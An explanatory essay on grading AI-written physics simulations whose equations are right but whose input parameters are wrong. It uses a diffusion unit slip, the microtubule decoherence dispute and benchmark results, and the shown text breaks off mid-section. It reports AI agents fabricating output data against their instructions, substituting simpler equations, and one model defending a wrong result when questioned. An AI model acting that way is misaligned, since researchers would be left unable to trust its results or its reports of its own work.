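# Grading AI-generated physics simulations when the theory is right and the parameters are wrong

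## What does it mean for a simulation to be right in theory and wrong in its numbers?

In the narrow sense, a physics simulation is a computer program that works out, step by step, how a mathematical model of a physical system behaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) also describes a broad sense, which includes choosing the model, coding it, interpreting the output and arguing from the output to a conclusion. Graders have to assess a simulation in the broad sense, because a program can do its arithmetic perfectly and still give a wrong answer to the question it was meant to address.

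AI systems now do much of this work. An AI research agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, with access to tools. It interprets a task, chooses an action such as searching documentation or running a program, and uses the result to choose the next action. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes an agent built around GEOS, an open-source simulator of fluids and rock underground, so that a user could describe a carbon dioxide storage problem in ordinary English and get a finished simulation. An agent that works on a research question typically gives its reviewer a paper, the code behind the figures and the logs of its runs. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) recommends archiving more, including the input files from every stage, the prompts, a record of failures and a table showing where each parameter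 came from.

### The layers of a simulation

Suppose a dissolved substance enters one face of a layer of water 10 micrometres (0.01 mm) thick. It diffuses through the water and is used up by a reaction as it goes. The far face is sealed. We want to know whether much of the substance reaches the far face or whether it runs out on the way.

Write c for the concentration at depth x. Diffusion moves the substance from high concentration to low, at a rate equal to the slope of c times a number D, the diffusion coefficient. The reaction removes it at a rate k times c. Once the profile has stopped changing, the net amount that diffusion brings into each thin slice of water must equal the amount that the reaction removes there. In symbols:

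D c'' = k c

Here c'' is the second derivative of c, the rate at which its slope changes with depth. Two conditions at the edges complete the problem: c has a known value at the open face, and its slope is zero at the sealed face because nothing crosses that face.

The AI system looks up D and finds 10⁻⁵, which is correct in square centimetres per second. But the code works in metres, and the system enters 10⁻⁵ square metres per second. A square centimetre is 10⁻⁴ square metres, so the entry should have been 10⁻⁹. Every equation is correct, but one input is 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) too large. That error is enough to make the run useless for answering the question, though showing why requires a separate calculation.

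Dividing a simulation into layers helps locate an error, and simulation engineers have long done this. *Uncertainty and error in computational simulations*, a 1997 paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, separated conceptual modelling, mathematical modelling, discretization (replacing continuous equations with arithmetic on a finite grid of points), programming, numerical solution and interpretation, and examined sources of error in each. For grading AI work, a slightly different division is more useful, one that gives the input numbers their own layer.

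| Layer | In the diffusion example | What an error there looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the substance reach the far face, or run out on the way? | The agent reports the average concentration in the layer, which nobody asked about |
| Formalism: the equations and approximations, before any numbers go in | D c'' = k c, with one open face and one sealed face | The agent treats the far face as open, so the substance leaks out there |
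| Parameters: the numbers the equations need from outside, with their units | D, k, the thickness, the concentration at the open face | 10⁻⁵ m²/s in place of 10⁻⁹ m²/s |
| Code | The lines that turn the equation into arithmetic on a grid | A flipped sign, so that the reaction creates the substance |
| Numerical solution | The computed concentration at each grid point | Four grid points across a profile that drops steeply |
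| Stated conclusion | The sentence in the paper that answers the question | A run at one value of k becomes a claim about every reaction |

Each layer accepts the ones above it without checking them. The code turns whatever value of D it receives into arithmetic, and the solver carries out that arithmetic. An error in an upper layer therefore carries through to the lower ones, and testing only the lower layers cannot detect it.

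The National Research Council's *Sources of Uncertainty and Error* (2012) follows the same chain through a more realistic case, an aluminium rod striking an aluminium plate at high speed. The analyst first decides what to predict, such as the depth of the hole to within a couple of millimetres. The analyst then judges that at such speeds the metal flows like a compressible fluid and its strength can be ignored, supplies viscosities and thermodynamic tables, picks a grid, and runs the code, which puts the rod about 0.7 centimetres into the plate. Any of these choices can introduce error, and some matter far more than others. According to the council, the conservation laws for mass, momentum and energy bring very little uncertainty. The uncertainty comes from the approximations and material properties needed to apply those laws to aluminium. I think that lesson is too general to rest on one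 example, but it fits the diffusion case exactly, where the textbook theory is right and the error is in a number.

### Verification and validation

Engineers check such work through verification and validation. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) quotes the engineer Patrick Roache's short version of the difference: "Verification deals with mathematics; validation deals with physics." Verification means checking whether the program solves the chosen equations correctly, and validation means checking whether the equations and inputs describe the real system well enough for the purpose.

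*Concepts and Practice of Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification* (Oberkampf, 2014) divides verification into two parts. Code verification tests the software and its algorithms, and solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular run. Oberkampf and colleagues list five main sources of error to check for: a grid that is too coarse, time steps that are too long, an iteration that stops too early, rounding, and programming mistakes. Errors from the first four can be negligible whatever the value of D.

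Validation compares a simulation with experimental data, but definitions of the term vary. Oberkampf and colleagues use it only for measuring how closely computation and experiment agree, not for judging whether the agreement is good enough. They say people in the US defense community include that judgment. A grader needs to make it under either definition. An error of a few percent in D would rarely change the answer to the diffusion question, but an error of a factor of 10,000 usually would.

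The unit slip is hard to classify in this scheme. Oberkampf and colleagues count modelling data as part of the conceptual model, which falls under validation, but they count mistakes in input files as programming errors, which fall under verification. So the slip belongs to verification if the agent had 10⁻⁹ in its derivation and typed 10⁻⁵, but to validation if it took 10⁻⁵ m²/s to be the true value, even though the line in the input file is the same in both cases. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) deals with the problem more directly by separately considering input pedigree, a record that traces each input from its source to the form in which the simulation uses it. The 2024 revision also requires units to be recorded, which was previously only a recommendation.

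### What a converged run shows

"Converged" can mean that a solver has repeated its calculation until the mismatch left in the equations is negligible, or that a finer grid no longer changes the answer. Both are useful, but the diffusion code will achieve both with the wrong D. The agent could even compare its code with the equation's exact solution and report agreement to ten digits, because both would use the same wrong D.

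*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents five runs of a diffusion problem around a circular hole, using MOOSE, an open-source simulation platform. Each run has a different error: the hole absorbs the substance instead of blocking it, a source is missing, the diffusion coefficient is uniform when it should vary by location, the run solves for the steady state when the request was for change over time, or the initial state is wrong. All five converge to plausible pictures. Only the uniform coefficient is clearly a parameter error, so convergence is no better evidence that the formalism is right than that the numbers are.

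Checks on physical consistency can also miss wrong parameters. One request to the system that Taverniers and colleagues were developing specified injecting carbon dioxide at 2 kilograms per second for 1,460 days and then stopping. The generated input files set the rate to 5 or 10 kilograms per second and never stopped the injection. The runs still passed a mass-balance check because the gas stored equaled the gas injected, as it does at any injection rate when mass is conserved.

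In a separate test, they planted seven defects in a working simulation and switched off the checks on its inputs. Five either stopped the run or failed a physics check afterwards, but two were missed. One gave the rock that is meant to seal the gas in the same permeability as the rock that stores it, a value that is physically possible but wrong for a seal. The other gave the solid rock a negative density, which passed because the density check at the end of the run covered only the fluid.

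Ordinary software tests check the structure of a simulation's code but don't supply the physically correct behaviour to compare its output against. *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (2026) calls this the "oracle gap". It leads to silent failures, in which a run finishes without an error message but gives a plausible, wrong result.

### Parameter errors and implementation errors

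A parameter error is a wrong value or unit in otherwise correct equations. An implementation error is a mistake in turning correct equations into code, such as a wrong sign or a missing factor. Both can produce wrong results without an error message, and the case study by Chiang and He has examples of each. In that study, a researcher new to the field used GPT and Claude models to build a simulation of graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, growing on copper foil in a hot, gas-filled tube.

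GPT set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 metres per second, but a hand calculation from the flow rate, pressure, temperature and tube width gives 3.45. The check at that stage tested whether the gas moved twice as fast along the centre of the tube as at the inlet. This is true at any speed in this kind of flow, so the check could not catch the error, and the wrong value remained through thirteen more prompts. Claude entered a molar mass of 12 grams per mole as 12 kilograms per mole, which is the same kind of mistake as the diffusion error.

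Claude made an implementation error by inverting the formula for gas density. The simulated graphene covered 98.5% of the surface within half a second, roughly 200 times too fast. The run still converged, the coverage stayed between zero and one, and the mass balance held to nearly machine precision. When the researcher questioned the speed, Claude defended it with three successive physical arguments, the second more elaborate than the first.

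Chiang and He call a run a "false summit" when it converges and looks plausible but contains wrong physics. They use "silent drift" for an unchecked value or geometric assumption that carries over from stage to stage. Their distinction roughly matches the one between implementation and parameter errors, but a false summit can also come from a bad choice of equation, and their table of failures lists both the inverted formula and the molar mass under units and parameters.

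For a reviewer, the practical difference between a theory error and a parameter error is where the evidence is. A flipped sign in the diffusion code contradicts the paper's derivation, so a reviewer can find it by comparing the two. A wrong diffusion coefficient D may not contradict anything in the submission. If the paper gives 10⁻⁵ m²/s and the code uses 10⁻⁵, they agree, and the reviewer needs outside information to see that the value is wrong. The exception is when the paper correctly gives D in cm²/s but the code uses the same number in metres. This is still a parameter error because the equations are unaffected, but the reviewer can find it from the submission alone.

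### Why the wrong number is easy to miss

In the diffusion example, the derivation is standard and correct, the code is tidy, the curves are smooth, and the logs show a clean run. A reviewer who has checked all of this has some reason to trust the author, and so also trusts the one line that sets D.

That line may look like any other. In *Physics simulation capabilities of LLMs*, an early test of GPT-4, Ali-Dib and Menou (2023) printed a diffusion script of about forty lines to introduce one of their software packages. Its layer runs from 0 to 1, its diffusion coefficient is left out and so equals 1, and it contains no units. That is fine for a demonstration, but code of this kind holds bare numbers, and once someone puts physical values into it, the units are recorded only in a comment or in the programmer's head. Ali-Dib and Menou listed poor handling of units among GPT-4's failings. They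 also counted errors line by line, and by that count the diffusion slip would be one wrong line in forty.

The origin of the number can be just as hard to see. Taverniers and colleagues' system logs every default that its fixed rules fill in, with the reason for it, but not the values that the language model wrote. Their remaining safeguard is to compare the inputs with the user's request, which works only for numbers the user gave. It can't check D in the diffusion example, because the user left that value to the agent.

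Expertise is limited help in catching this error because the digits are right. A reader who has worked with diffusion in water remembers the coefficient as 10⁻⁵ and accepts that number in the code without checking the units. They would be more likely to notice a random wrong number.

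## Why can one wrong parameter make the whole result uninformative?

The diffusion problem has an exact solution, so we can see what the wrong D does without running any code. If we measure depth as a fraction of the layer's thickness L, then D, k and L appear in the equation only in one combination:

Da = kL²/D

This is a Damköhler number, after the German chemist Gerhard Damköhler, and its units cancel. A molecule takes roughly L²/D to diffuse across the layer and lasts roughly 1/k before it reacts, so Da is the crossing time divided by the survival time. The solution gives the concentration at the sealed far face as a share of the concentration at the open face:

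share = 1/cosh(√Da)

Here cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, a function that stays close to 1 for small inputs and grows exponentially for large ones.

The layer is 10 micrometres thick, so with the right D a crossing takes about a tenth of a second. If k is 100 per second, a typical molecule lasts a hundredth of a second. Da is then 10 and the share is about 8.5%, so most of the substance is lost on the way. With the wrong D, a crossing takes 10 microseconds, Da is 0.001 and the share is 99.95%, so the run wrongly shows almost none of the substance being lost.

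A simulation that fails at one reaction rate might still be useful at others. Suppose the rate k is uncertain, with candidate values from 1 to 1,000 per second. The table gives the share for each value, along with a milder error for comparison.

| k (per second) | Right D | D ten times too large | D 10,000 times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.5% | 99.9995% |
| 10 | 65% | 95% | 99.995% |
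| 100 | 8.5% | 65% | 99.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.009% | 8.5% | 99.5% |

With the right D, the share falls from nearly everything to nearly nothing as k rises. With D 10,000 times too large, it never drops below 99%, so a chemist comparing four reactions would get the same answer for all four. A tenfold error is also serious, since it turns 8.5% into 65% at k = 100. But the share in that column still falls steeply, because the column contains the right values moved down a row.

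### Uninformative and inaccurate results

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one answer over another. It is the probability of getting that result if one answer is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the other is true. The odds after seeing the result are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. A result is uninformative about a question when the ratio is close to 1 for every pair of answers under consideration, meaning that the result was about equally likely whichever answer was true.

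The diffusion code is deterministic, so the probabilities must come from how far a reader trusts its output. Suppose the reader allows a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With the right D, the outputs for k = 1 and k = 100 are more than 86 points apart, so an output that matches one of them favours that k over the other by an enormous ratio. With the wrong D, even k = 1 and k = 1,000 are only half a point apart, so an output exactly equal to the value for k = 1 favours it over k = 1,000 by a ratio of only 1.13. The outputs still differ slightly, so a reader who knew D was wrong could work back from 99.95% to k = 100, but that reader would correct D and rerun the code instead.

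A result can be uninformative without being far from the truth. If k is really 1, the faulty run gives 99.9995% when the true value is 95%. The error is only five percentage points, and the conclusion that the substance reaches the far face is correct. But the run would have supported the same conclusion at k = 1,000, so reaching the correct conclusion is not evidence of anything. Even a simulation with no errors can be uninformative. If the candidates for k were 0.001 and 0.01, the correct D would give more than 99.9% for both.

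The same error has a different effect when the agent fits the simulation to a measurement. Suppose an experiment finds a share of 8.5%, and the agent adjusts k until the simulation matches. Only Da affects the share, so the fit gives Da = 10. With the wrong D, this means a k of one million per second, when the true value is 100. The estimate is too high by a factor of 10,000, but it still responds to the data, and dividing by that factor corrects it.

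### How an input error changes the regime

Da = 1 roughly separates two kinds of behaviour, called regimes. Well below Da = 1, diffusion refills the layer faster than the reaction empties it, and the share is approximately 1 − Da/2. Raising k a hundredfold, from Da = 0.0001 to Da = 0.01, lowers the share by only about half a percentage point. Well above Da = 1, the reaction uses up the substance near the open face, and the share is approximately 2e^(−√Da), which falls rapidly as Da grows.

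The four candidate rates have true Da values from 0.1 to 100, on both sides of the boundary. The wrong D moves all four to the diffusion side. A D 10,000 times too small would move them all to the reaction side, where less than a trillionth of the substance would arrive, whichever of the four rates was used. In both cases the code still includes the weaker effect. A reviewer who checks that the program includes the reaction will find it written correctly, even though it has almost no effect on the result.

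Many formulas also magnify an input error before it reaches the boundary. Da depends on the square of thickness, so typing 10 millimetres instead of 10 micrometres, a factor of 1,000, multiplies Da by a million. Exponentials can magnify errors far more. Chemists usually take a reaction rate as proportional to e^(−E/RT), where E is the activation energy, R the gas constant and T the temperature in kelvin. Suppose the activation energy is 50 kilojoules per mole and the room is at 25 °C, or 298 kelvin. If an agent enters 25 for T, the temperature is about a twelfth of its correct value and the rate is about 96 orders of magnitude too low, so the simulation shows essentially no reaction.

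Developmental biologists have had a real argument over a much smaller discrepancy in a diffusion coefficient. Fruit-fly embryos make a protein called Bicoid at the head end, and its concentration falls towards the tail. Cells use this gradient to determine their position. In the standard model, which closely resembles the diffusion example, the protein decays as it diffuses. An early measurement put its diffusion coefficient at 0.3 square micrometres per second, about a tenth of the value for inert molecules of similar size. According to *Patterning principles of morphogen gradients*, that low figure led researchers to look for other mechanisms, and later measurements gave about 7. Diffusion over 100 micrometres takes around nine hours at the low value and 24 minutes at the high one. The embryo sets up its gradient within a few hours, so the diffusion coefficient determines whether the standard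 model is possible.

Sigaut, Pearson and colleagues (2014), in *Messages Do Diffuse Faster than Messengers*, tried to reconcile the two values, which came from different optical techniques. Decay rates are also disputed, and *Bicoid gradient formation mechanism and dynamics revealed by protein lifetime analysis* reports that such uncertainties have hindered attempts to distinguish the candidate mechanisms. The dispute arose because the parameter was hard to measure, not because someone entered the wrong unit, and the models could not settle the question without its value.

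### When a large error does little harm

Many large errors don't change the conclusion. The diffusion equation is linear in c, so if the agent enters a concentration at the open face that is a thousand times too high, every concentration in the layer will be a thousand times too high and the share at the far face will stay the same. A paper that reports the share would still be right, although one that reports amounts would be badly wrong. If the equation weren't linear, because the reaction removed the substance at a rate proportional to c², the concentration at the open face would become part of the dimensionless number and the same error could change the regime.

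Errors can also cancel when the claim depends only on a ratio. Suppose the agent finds D and k in a source that gives both per minute, and enters them as if they were per second. Each value is then 60 times too large, but Da and the whole steady profile are unchanged. The paper would be wrong only if it stated how long the profile takes to settle.

A parameter sweep, in which the agent repeats the run over a range of values, can also rescue a result. An agent that plots the share for every D from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ m²/s produces a correct curve, whichever value it assumes is right. Its text may quote 99.95% from the wrong end of the curve, but a reader who knows the right D can take the answer from the figure. This only works if the sweep includes the true value. If the agent varies the wrong D by a factor of ten in each direction, with k at 100, the share stays above 99% throughout, and the paper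 could then present the sweep as proof that the result is robust.

The true answer may also be so far from the boundary that a large error doesn't move the result across it. At k = 1,000, a tenfold error in D raises the share from 0.009% to 8.5%, and the substance still mostly runs out. Authors often cite a margin like this when their inputs are rough.

### How long do quantum states last in microtubules?

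One well-known appeal to margin led to a dispute in which two groups of researchers used closely related formulas and got answers eight or nine orders of magnitude apart.

In quantum mechanics, an object can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as two different positions. Interaction with the surroundings destroys the superposition, a process called decoherence. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that consciousness depends on quantum computation in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. In their theory, Orch OR, superpositions in the tubes have to last long enough to affect what neurons do.

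In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how long quantum superpositions in the brain would last. He began with whole neurons, in which about a million sodium ions would be both inside and outside the cell, and found that collisions would destroy the superposition in 10⁻²⁰ seconds. A neuron takes 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ seconds to fire. He noted that even if a single ion crossed the membrane, the superposition would last 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, so with an error of a factor of a million in the number of ions, it would still end long before the neuron fired. Nobody in the dispute defends superpositions of whole neurons.

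For microtubules he considered the electrical pull of the nearest ion in the surrounding fluid:

τ ≈ 4πε₀ a³ √(m k_B T) / (N q² s)

Here τ is the decoherence time, a is the distance to the ion, m is the ion's mass and k_B T is the thermal energy. N is the number of charges in superposition, q is the charge of an electron, s is the distance between the two superposed positions, and ε₀ is the permittivity of empty space, a constant that sets the strength of electrical forces. Tegmark calculated a decoherence time of about 10⁻¹³ seconds. He compared it with the 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds that an electrical disturbance takes to travel along a short tube, and with the 0.01 to 1 second typical of thought. The ratio of the two times in each comparison plays the same role as Da. When decoherence is much faster than the other process, the system behaves classically. Tegmark granted that pushing inputs such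 as the charge to their plausible limits could change his rates by a few orders of magnitude, but held that this could not change the conclusion.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, disputed almost every input.

| | Tegmark | Hagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is in superposition | A kink in the tube's electrical polarization, at two places along the tube | A tubulin protein, the tube's building block, in two shapes |
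| Separation s | At least 24 nanometres, the tube's diameter | Femtometres (10⁻¹⁵ m), the size of an atomic nucleus |
| Electrical source | About 1,000 unit charges | A dipole: separated positive and negative charge |
| Distance a to the ion | About 26 nanometres | About 14 nanometres |
| Weakening of the force by the surrounding medium | None | Tenfold |
| Decoherence time | 10⁻¹³ s | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ s |

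The decoherence time is inversely proportional to the separation s, so the difference in s alone accounts for about seven of those eight or nine orders of magnitude. Each value of s comes from a different picture of what is in superposition, so neither is a slip. Hagan and colleagues say Tegmark criticized a hybrid model that nobody had proposed, which is a fair complaint if his target was Orch OR.

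But their own separation is open to question. They considered several possibilities, including a shift of the whole protein by a tenth of its radius, and chose the width of a nucleus because it dominates in Penrose's theory of gravitational collapse. It isn't obvious why a distance chosen for its gravitational effect should also be right for an electrical calculation. The protein unit is about 4 nanometres across, so a tenth of its radius is about 0.2 nanometres. Using that value would undo roughly five orders of magnitude of their revision.

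A modest disagreement about the distance to the ion grows because the formulas raise that distance to a power. Tegmark adds 2 nanometres to the tube's diameter, while Hagan and colleagues add it to the radius. The two distances differ by less than a factor of two, but a factor of two becomes eight when cubed and sixteen in the dipole formula, which uses the fourth power. Hagan and colleagues' correction shortens the time, which works against their own argument.

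Hagan and colleagues also objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer as temperature rises, the reverse of what experimenters see. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, answered that the formula is an approximation for warm conditions, and derived another for cold conditions in which the lifetime falls as temperature rises. They then put Tegmark's distances into Hagan and colleagues' dipole formula and got a lifetime of about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. They sided with neither camp, rejecting gravitational collapse but thinking a quantum account of the brain might survive without it.

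How much of Tegmark's margin remains depends on which process the decoherence time is compared with. A decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds is longer than the disturbance takes to cross a short tube, so by that comparison the margin is gone. Hagan and colleagues point out that a time this long also undermines the derivation, which assumes that decoherence finishes before anything else has moved. But it is still much shorter than a thought. To reach 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, they have to suppose that a gel around bundles of microtubules keeps disruptive ions hundreds of nanometres away.

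Later estimates still disagree. *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) cites 1 to 100 femtoseconds, at or below Tegmark's figure, while *On the potential of microtubules for scalable quantum computation*, by supporters of quantum effects in microtubules, gives about a microsecond. Some later papers also misreport the inputs. *Quantum theories of consciousness* gives Tegmark's separation as 10⁻¹⁸ metres, ten orders of magnitude below the value in his paper. Measurements could settle the disagreement, but according to *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, nobody has demonstrated quantum processing in the microtubules of a living organism.

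### Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

Tegmark's margin was good protection against errors in the inputs he considered, and much weaker protection against the objection that he had modelled the wrong thing. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, treat this problem in general, with catastrophic risks as their subject. A calculation that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, they argue, really gives the chance of disaster if the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then:

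P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The calculation supplies only P(X|A), the probability of X given that A holds. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second half of the formula is then one in a million. That makes the total risk about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

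Risk analysts usually divide their doubts into uncertainty about the model and uncertainty about its parameters. Ord and colleagues find this too crude, because it leaves out arithmetic mistakes and failures of the underlying theory. They split soundness into three conditions: the theory is adequate (T), the model built from it is adequate (M), and the calculations are correct (C). If calculation mistakes are independent of the other two, then:

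P(A) = P(T) P(M|T) P(C)

Errors can be sorted into failures of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody then knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test was a failure of the model. Its designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of one form of lithium, so they predicted 4 to 8 megatons and the bomb yielded 15. Parameter uncertainty falls under the model, and confusion of units falls under calculation. The diffusion slip could be either, for the same reason that it could belong to validation or verification.

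Theories and models need to be adequate, meaning able to predict the relevant features at the precision the question needs. A model with a harmless parameter error passes this test because it is still good enough for the claim.

One estimate treats one mistake per thousand simple calculations as reasonable, based on hospital studies that put dose errors at about 1 to 2% of drug administrations. The analogy is loose, but even a low error rate can undermine a long argument. One safety analysis for a particle collider put the risk of a catastrophe below two in a billion per year, after about 30 steps of reasoning. With a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the analysis reported. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a still more extreme figure from the physicist Michelangelo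 Mangano, who told a conference that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰, though no chain of human reasoning is anywhere near that reliable.

The method's weak point is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what its value is. They also note that the correction matters mainly for extreme claims, since a small chance of error might only move an estimate of 10% to 10.001%.

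The missing term is easier to supply for an uninformative run, because such a run leaves the reader with whatever they believed before it. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent run in ten contains the 10,000-fold slip, that the slip always makes the run show the substance getting through, and that the other nine runs are always right. Before the run, the reader thinks the substance is equally likely to get through or run out. If the run shows it getting through, the chance that the run is sound falls from 9 in 10 to 9 in 11, because the slip always produces this result and a sound run produces it only half the time. In the other 2 cases in 11, the reader is back to even odds, so the probability that the substance gets through is 9/11 + ½ × 2/11, or about 91%.

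The report's likelihood ratio is at most 10, no matter how fine the grid is or how tightly the solver converged. A report that the substance runs out would be much stronger evidence, because this error can't produce that result.

Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a conclusion with independent arguments, because it loses its support only if all of them fail. The main safety study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider took this approach, arguing that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would be unlikely to lose their electric charge in the way a dangerous scenario requires, and that even if both claims were wrong, the survival of very dense stars would rule out rapid destruction of the Earth. Repeating a simulation protects only against mistakes that the repeats don't share, so two different solvers that read D from the same input file will agree on 99.95%.

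## How often do AI systems get the method right and the numbers wrong?

Nobody seems to have published a rate for parameter errors alone. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare AI systems, mostly record whether the final numbers are right. A few also grade the method, which shows how far the two scores differ. But a low score for numbers can come from a wrong input, a coding mistake or a file of invented data, so estimating the rate of parameter errors requires sorting the failures by cause.

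### GPT-4 in 2023

Ali-Dib and Menou wrote 47 problems on planetary orbits, stars, one-dimensional fluids and a chaotic system, at the level of a take-home exam for PhD students. GPT-4 had to solve each one by writing code for a standard simulation package, without running the code or looking anything up. Ali-Dib and Menou graded the solutions by reading the code and judged that about 40% could earn a passing grade, though none was fully satisfactory.

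Many of the recurring faults were in the numbers. GPT-4 got simple unit conversions wrong and confused physical units with code units, the scaled units a package calculates in. It chose run lengths, time steps and parameter ranges without a physical reason. In one orbit problem, it set a time step of half Neptune's orbital period, which is far too long to follow an orbit, although the package would have adjusted the step automatically. When a problem placed an object between two planets, GPT-4 always put it halfway between their orbits.

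The AI model could supply the orbits of Solar System planets from their names alone, but it got the masses and orbits of planets around other stars wrong. This suggests that it recalled parameters better when the literature repeats them often, which is little help in research on less familiar systems.

### Reproducing published papers

The most direct comparison of method and numbers is *PRBench*, by Qiu, Deng and colleagues at Peking University (2026). They asked AI agents to reproduce the computed results of 30 published physics papers in 11 subfields, including nuclear physics, plasma physics and quantum optics. They chose papers that explain their methods fully enough to follow without other references, and whose calculations take a few hours at most. A specialist reproduced each paper from start to finish and saved the results as tables of numbers, which another specialist checked.

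An agent received the full text of the paper and an instruction that listed the required outputs and the input parameters. It had to write its own code and run it in an isolated environment. A second agent then graded the work against the specialist's code and results, using a detailed rubric, on four dimensions:

- methodology: whether the agent identified the paper's key formulas, algorithms and measured quantities
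- code: whether its program carried out the paper's procedure
- data accuracy: how closely its numbers matched the reference, within a tolerance set for each task
- completeness: whether it produced all the required files, with real content in them

Each agent attempted every task three times, and the table gives the average scores in percent. The overall score is a weighted average in which data accuracy counts most. Codex and OpenCode are harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools.

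| Model and harness | Methodology | Code | Data accuracy | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 78 | 43 | 21 | 92 | 34 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 72 | 36 | 16 | 90 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode | 62 | 22 | 11 | 81 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 in OpenCode | 63 | 19 | 9 | 84 | 18.5 |
| Minimax 2.7 in OpenCode | 56 | 16 | 10 | 86 | 18 |
| GLM-5 in OpenCode | 50.5 | 19 | 11 | 67 | 18 |

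Every agent scored much lower on data than on methodology. Qiu and colleagues also found that no agent ever scored above 0.9 on all four dimensions of a task.

The paper gave the agents the theory, so the 78% methodology score measures careful reading more than judgment in physics. The 21% score is an average of partial scores, not the share of numbers or runs that were right.

### Which of these failures were parameter errors?

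Qiu and colleagues describe their agents' failures case by case but do not separate wrong inputs from other mistakes. The clearest candidate for a parameter error is in a task on shaping very short laser pulses, where the agent overestimated two chirp parameters by factors of 20 and 62. Chirp is the rise or fall in a pulse's frequency as it passes. Qiu and colleagues don't explain where the agent's values came from. If the agent calculated them with a faulty formula, the error was in the implementation.

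The same run contained a definite implementation error. The agent left out a step that reorders the data before an inverse Fourier transform, which turns a spectrum back into a pulse in time. This moved the centre of the pulse by 500 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) and left almost nothing in the required time window, so the output would have been nearly blank whatever the chirp. Anyone who restored the missing step would still have had to find a second error, which the original output did not reveal.

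In another case, the agent misread a symbol. The source paper was about lattice quantum chromodynamics, in which physicists calculate the behaviour of quarks on a grid of points. Its equations used the quark mass, and k stood for the string tension, which describes the force between quarks that are far apart. The agent switched to a modern form of the equations, which replaces the quark mass with a "hopping parameter", κ (the Greek letter kappa), and then read the paper's k as κ. The modern form is legitimate, and the problem came from confusing two quantities, so this is closer to a parameter error than to anything else.

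Most of the other cases are implementation errors, which Qiu and colleagues call the most pervasive kind of failure. In a task on atoms in strong laser fields, the agent described the equations correctly but reversed a threshold condition, which excluded the main ways electrons escape. In another task, a missing factor of i (the square root of −1) turned a whole array of results into "not a number" entries.

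Some agents changed the equations themselves. One nuclear physics task required a model in which each particle moves in a field that depends on all the others, but the agent solved a simpler equation with a fixed field. Its run gave reasonably good total binding energies and nuclear sizes, but the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the tolerance was 0.5 million.

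Settings that the source paper left out are harder to classify. Published papers often only partly specify starting values, grid spacing, cut-offs and when a solver should stop. The agents tended to fill these gaps with the most common choices, without working out what suited the paper. Like a diffusion coefficient, these settings are numbers that the program needs as input, though they are not physical properties. A bad choice can lead a solver to converge on the wrong solution.

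In several tasks the agents made up data. Usually an agent wrote a plausible simulation that crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly, then filled the output files using a simplified formula or fixed values typed into the script. In a task on chains of quantum particles, the plotting scripts didn't use the simulation results. They drew exponential curves with preset decay constants, and several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude. The instructions prohibited making up data, but Qiu and colleagues think the agents lost track of the rule over a long run.

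The agents also rarely traced a strange result back to its cause. One script in an electrodynamics task finished without an error message but produced no data. Qiu and colleagues saw almost no attempts to compare intermediate values with known limits or to test a routine on a case with an exact answer. That would explain why errors of every kind went uncorrected.

Only two of the named cases look like parameter errors. But agents have few chances to make such errors in PRBench, because its instructions list input parameters and its papers had to be self-contained. The benchmark therefore mostly excludes the risk that an agent will use a wrong value when it has to find a parameter itself, such as a diffusion coefficient.

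### Motion with the right shape and the wrong gravity

Video generators, which produce a clip from a starting image and a text description, allow a cleaner measurement. A researcher can track an object in the clip, test whether its motion follows the right kind of curve, and then calculate the physical parameter from that curve.

*GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested six generators on scenes with real objects, whose motion had been measured with motion-capture cameras. Each generator received the opening frame and a description of the scene. One task involved a ball that falls and bounces. An object falling from rest with constant acceleration a covers a distance of ½at² in time t, so plotting distance against t² gives a straight line with a slope of a/2. The straightness of the line tests the form of the law, and the slope gives the parameter a.

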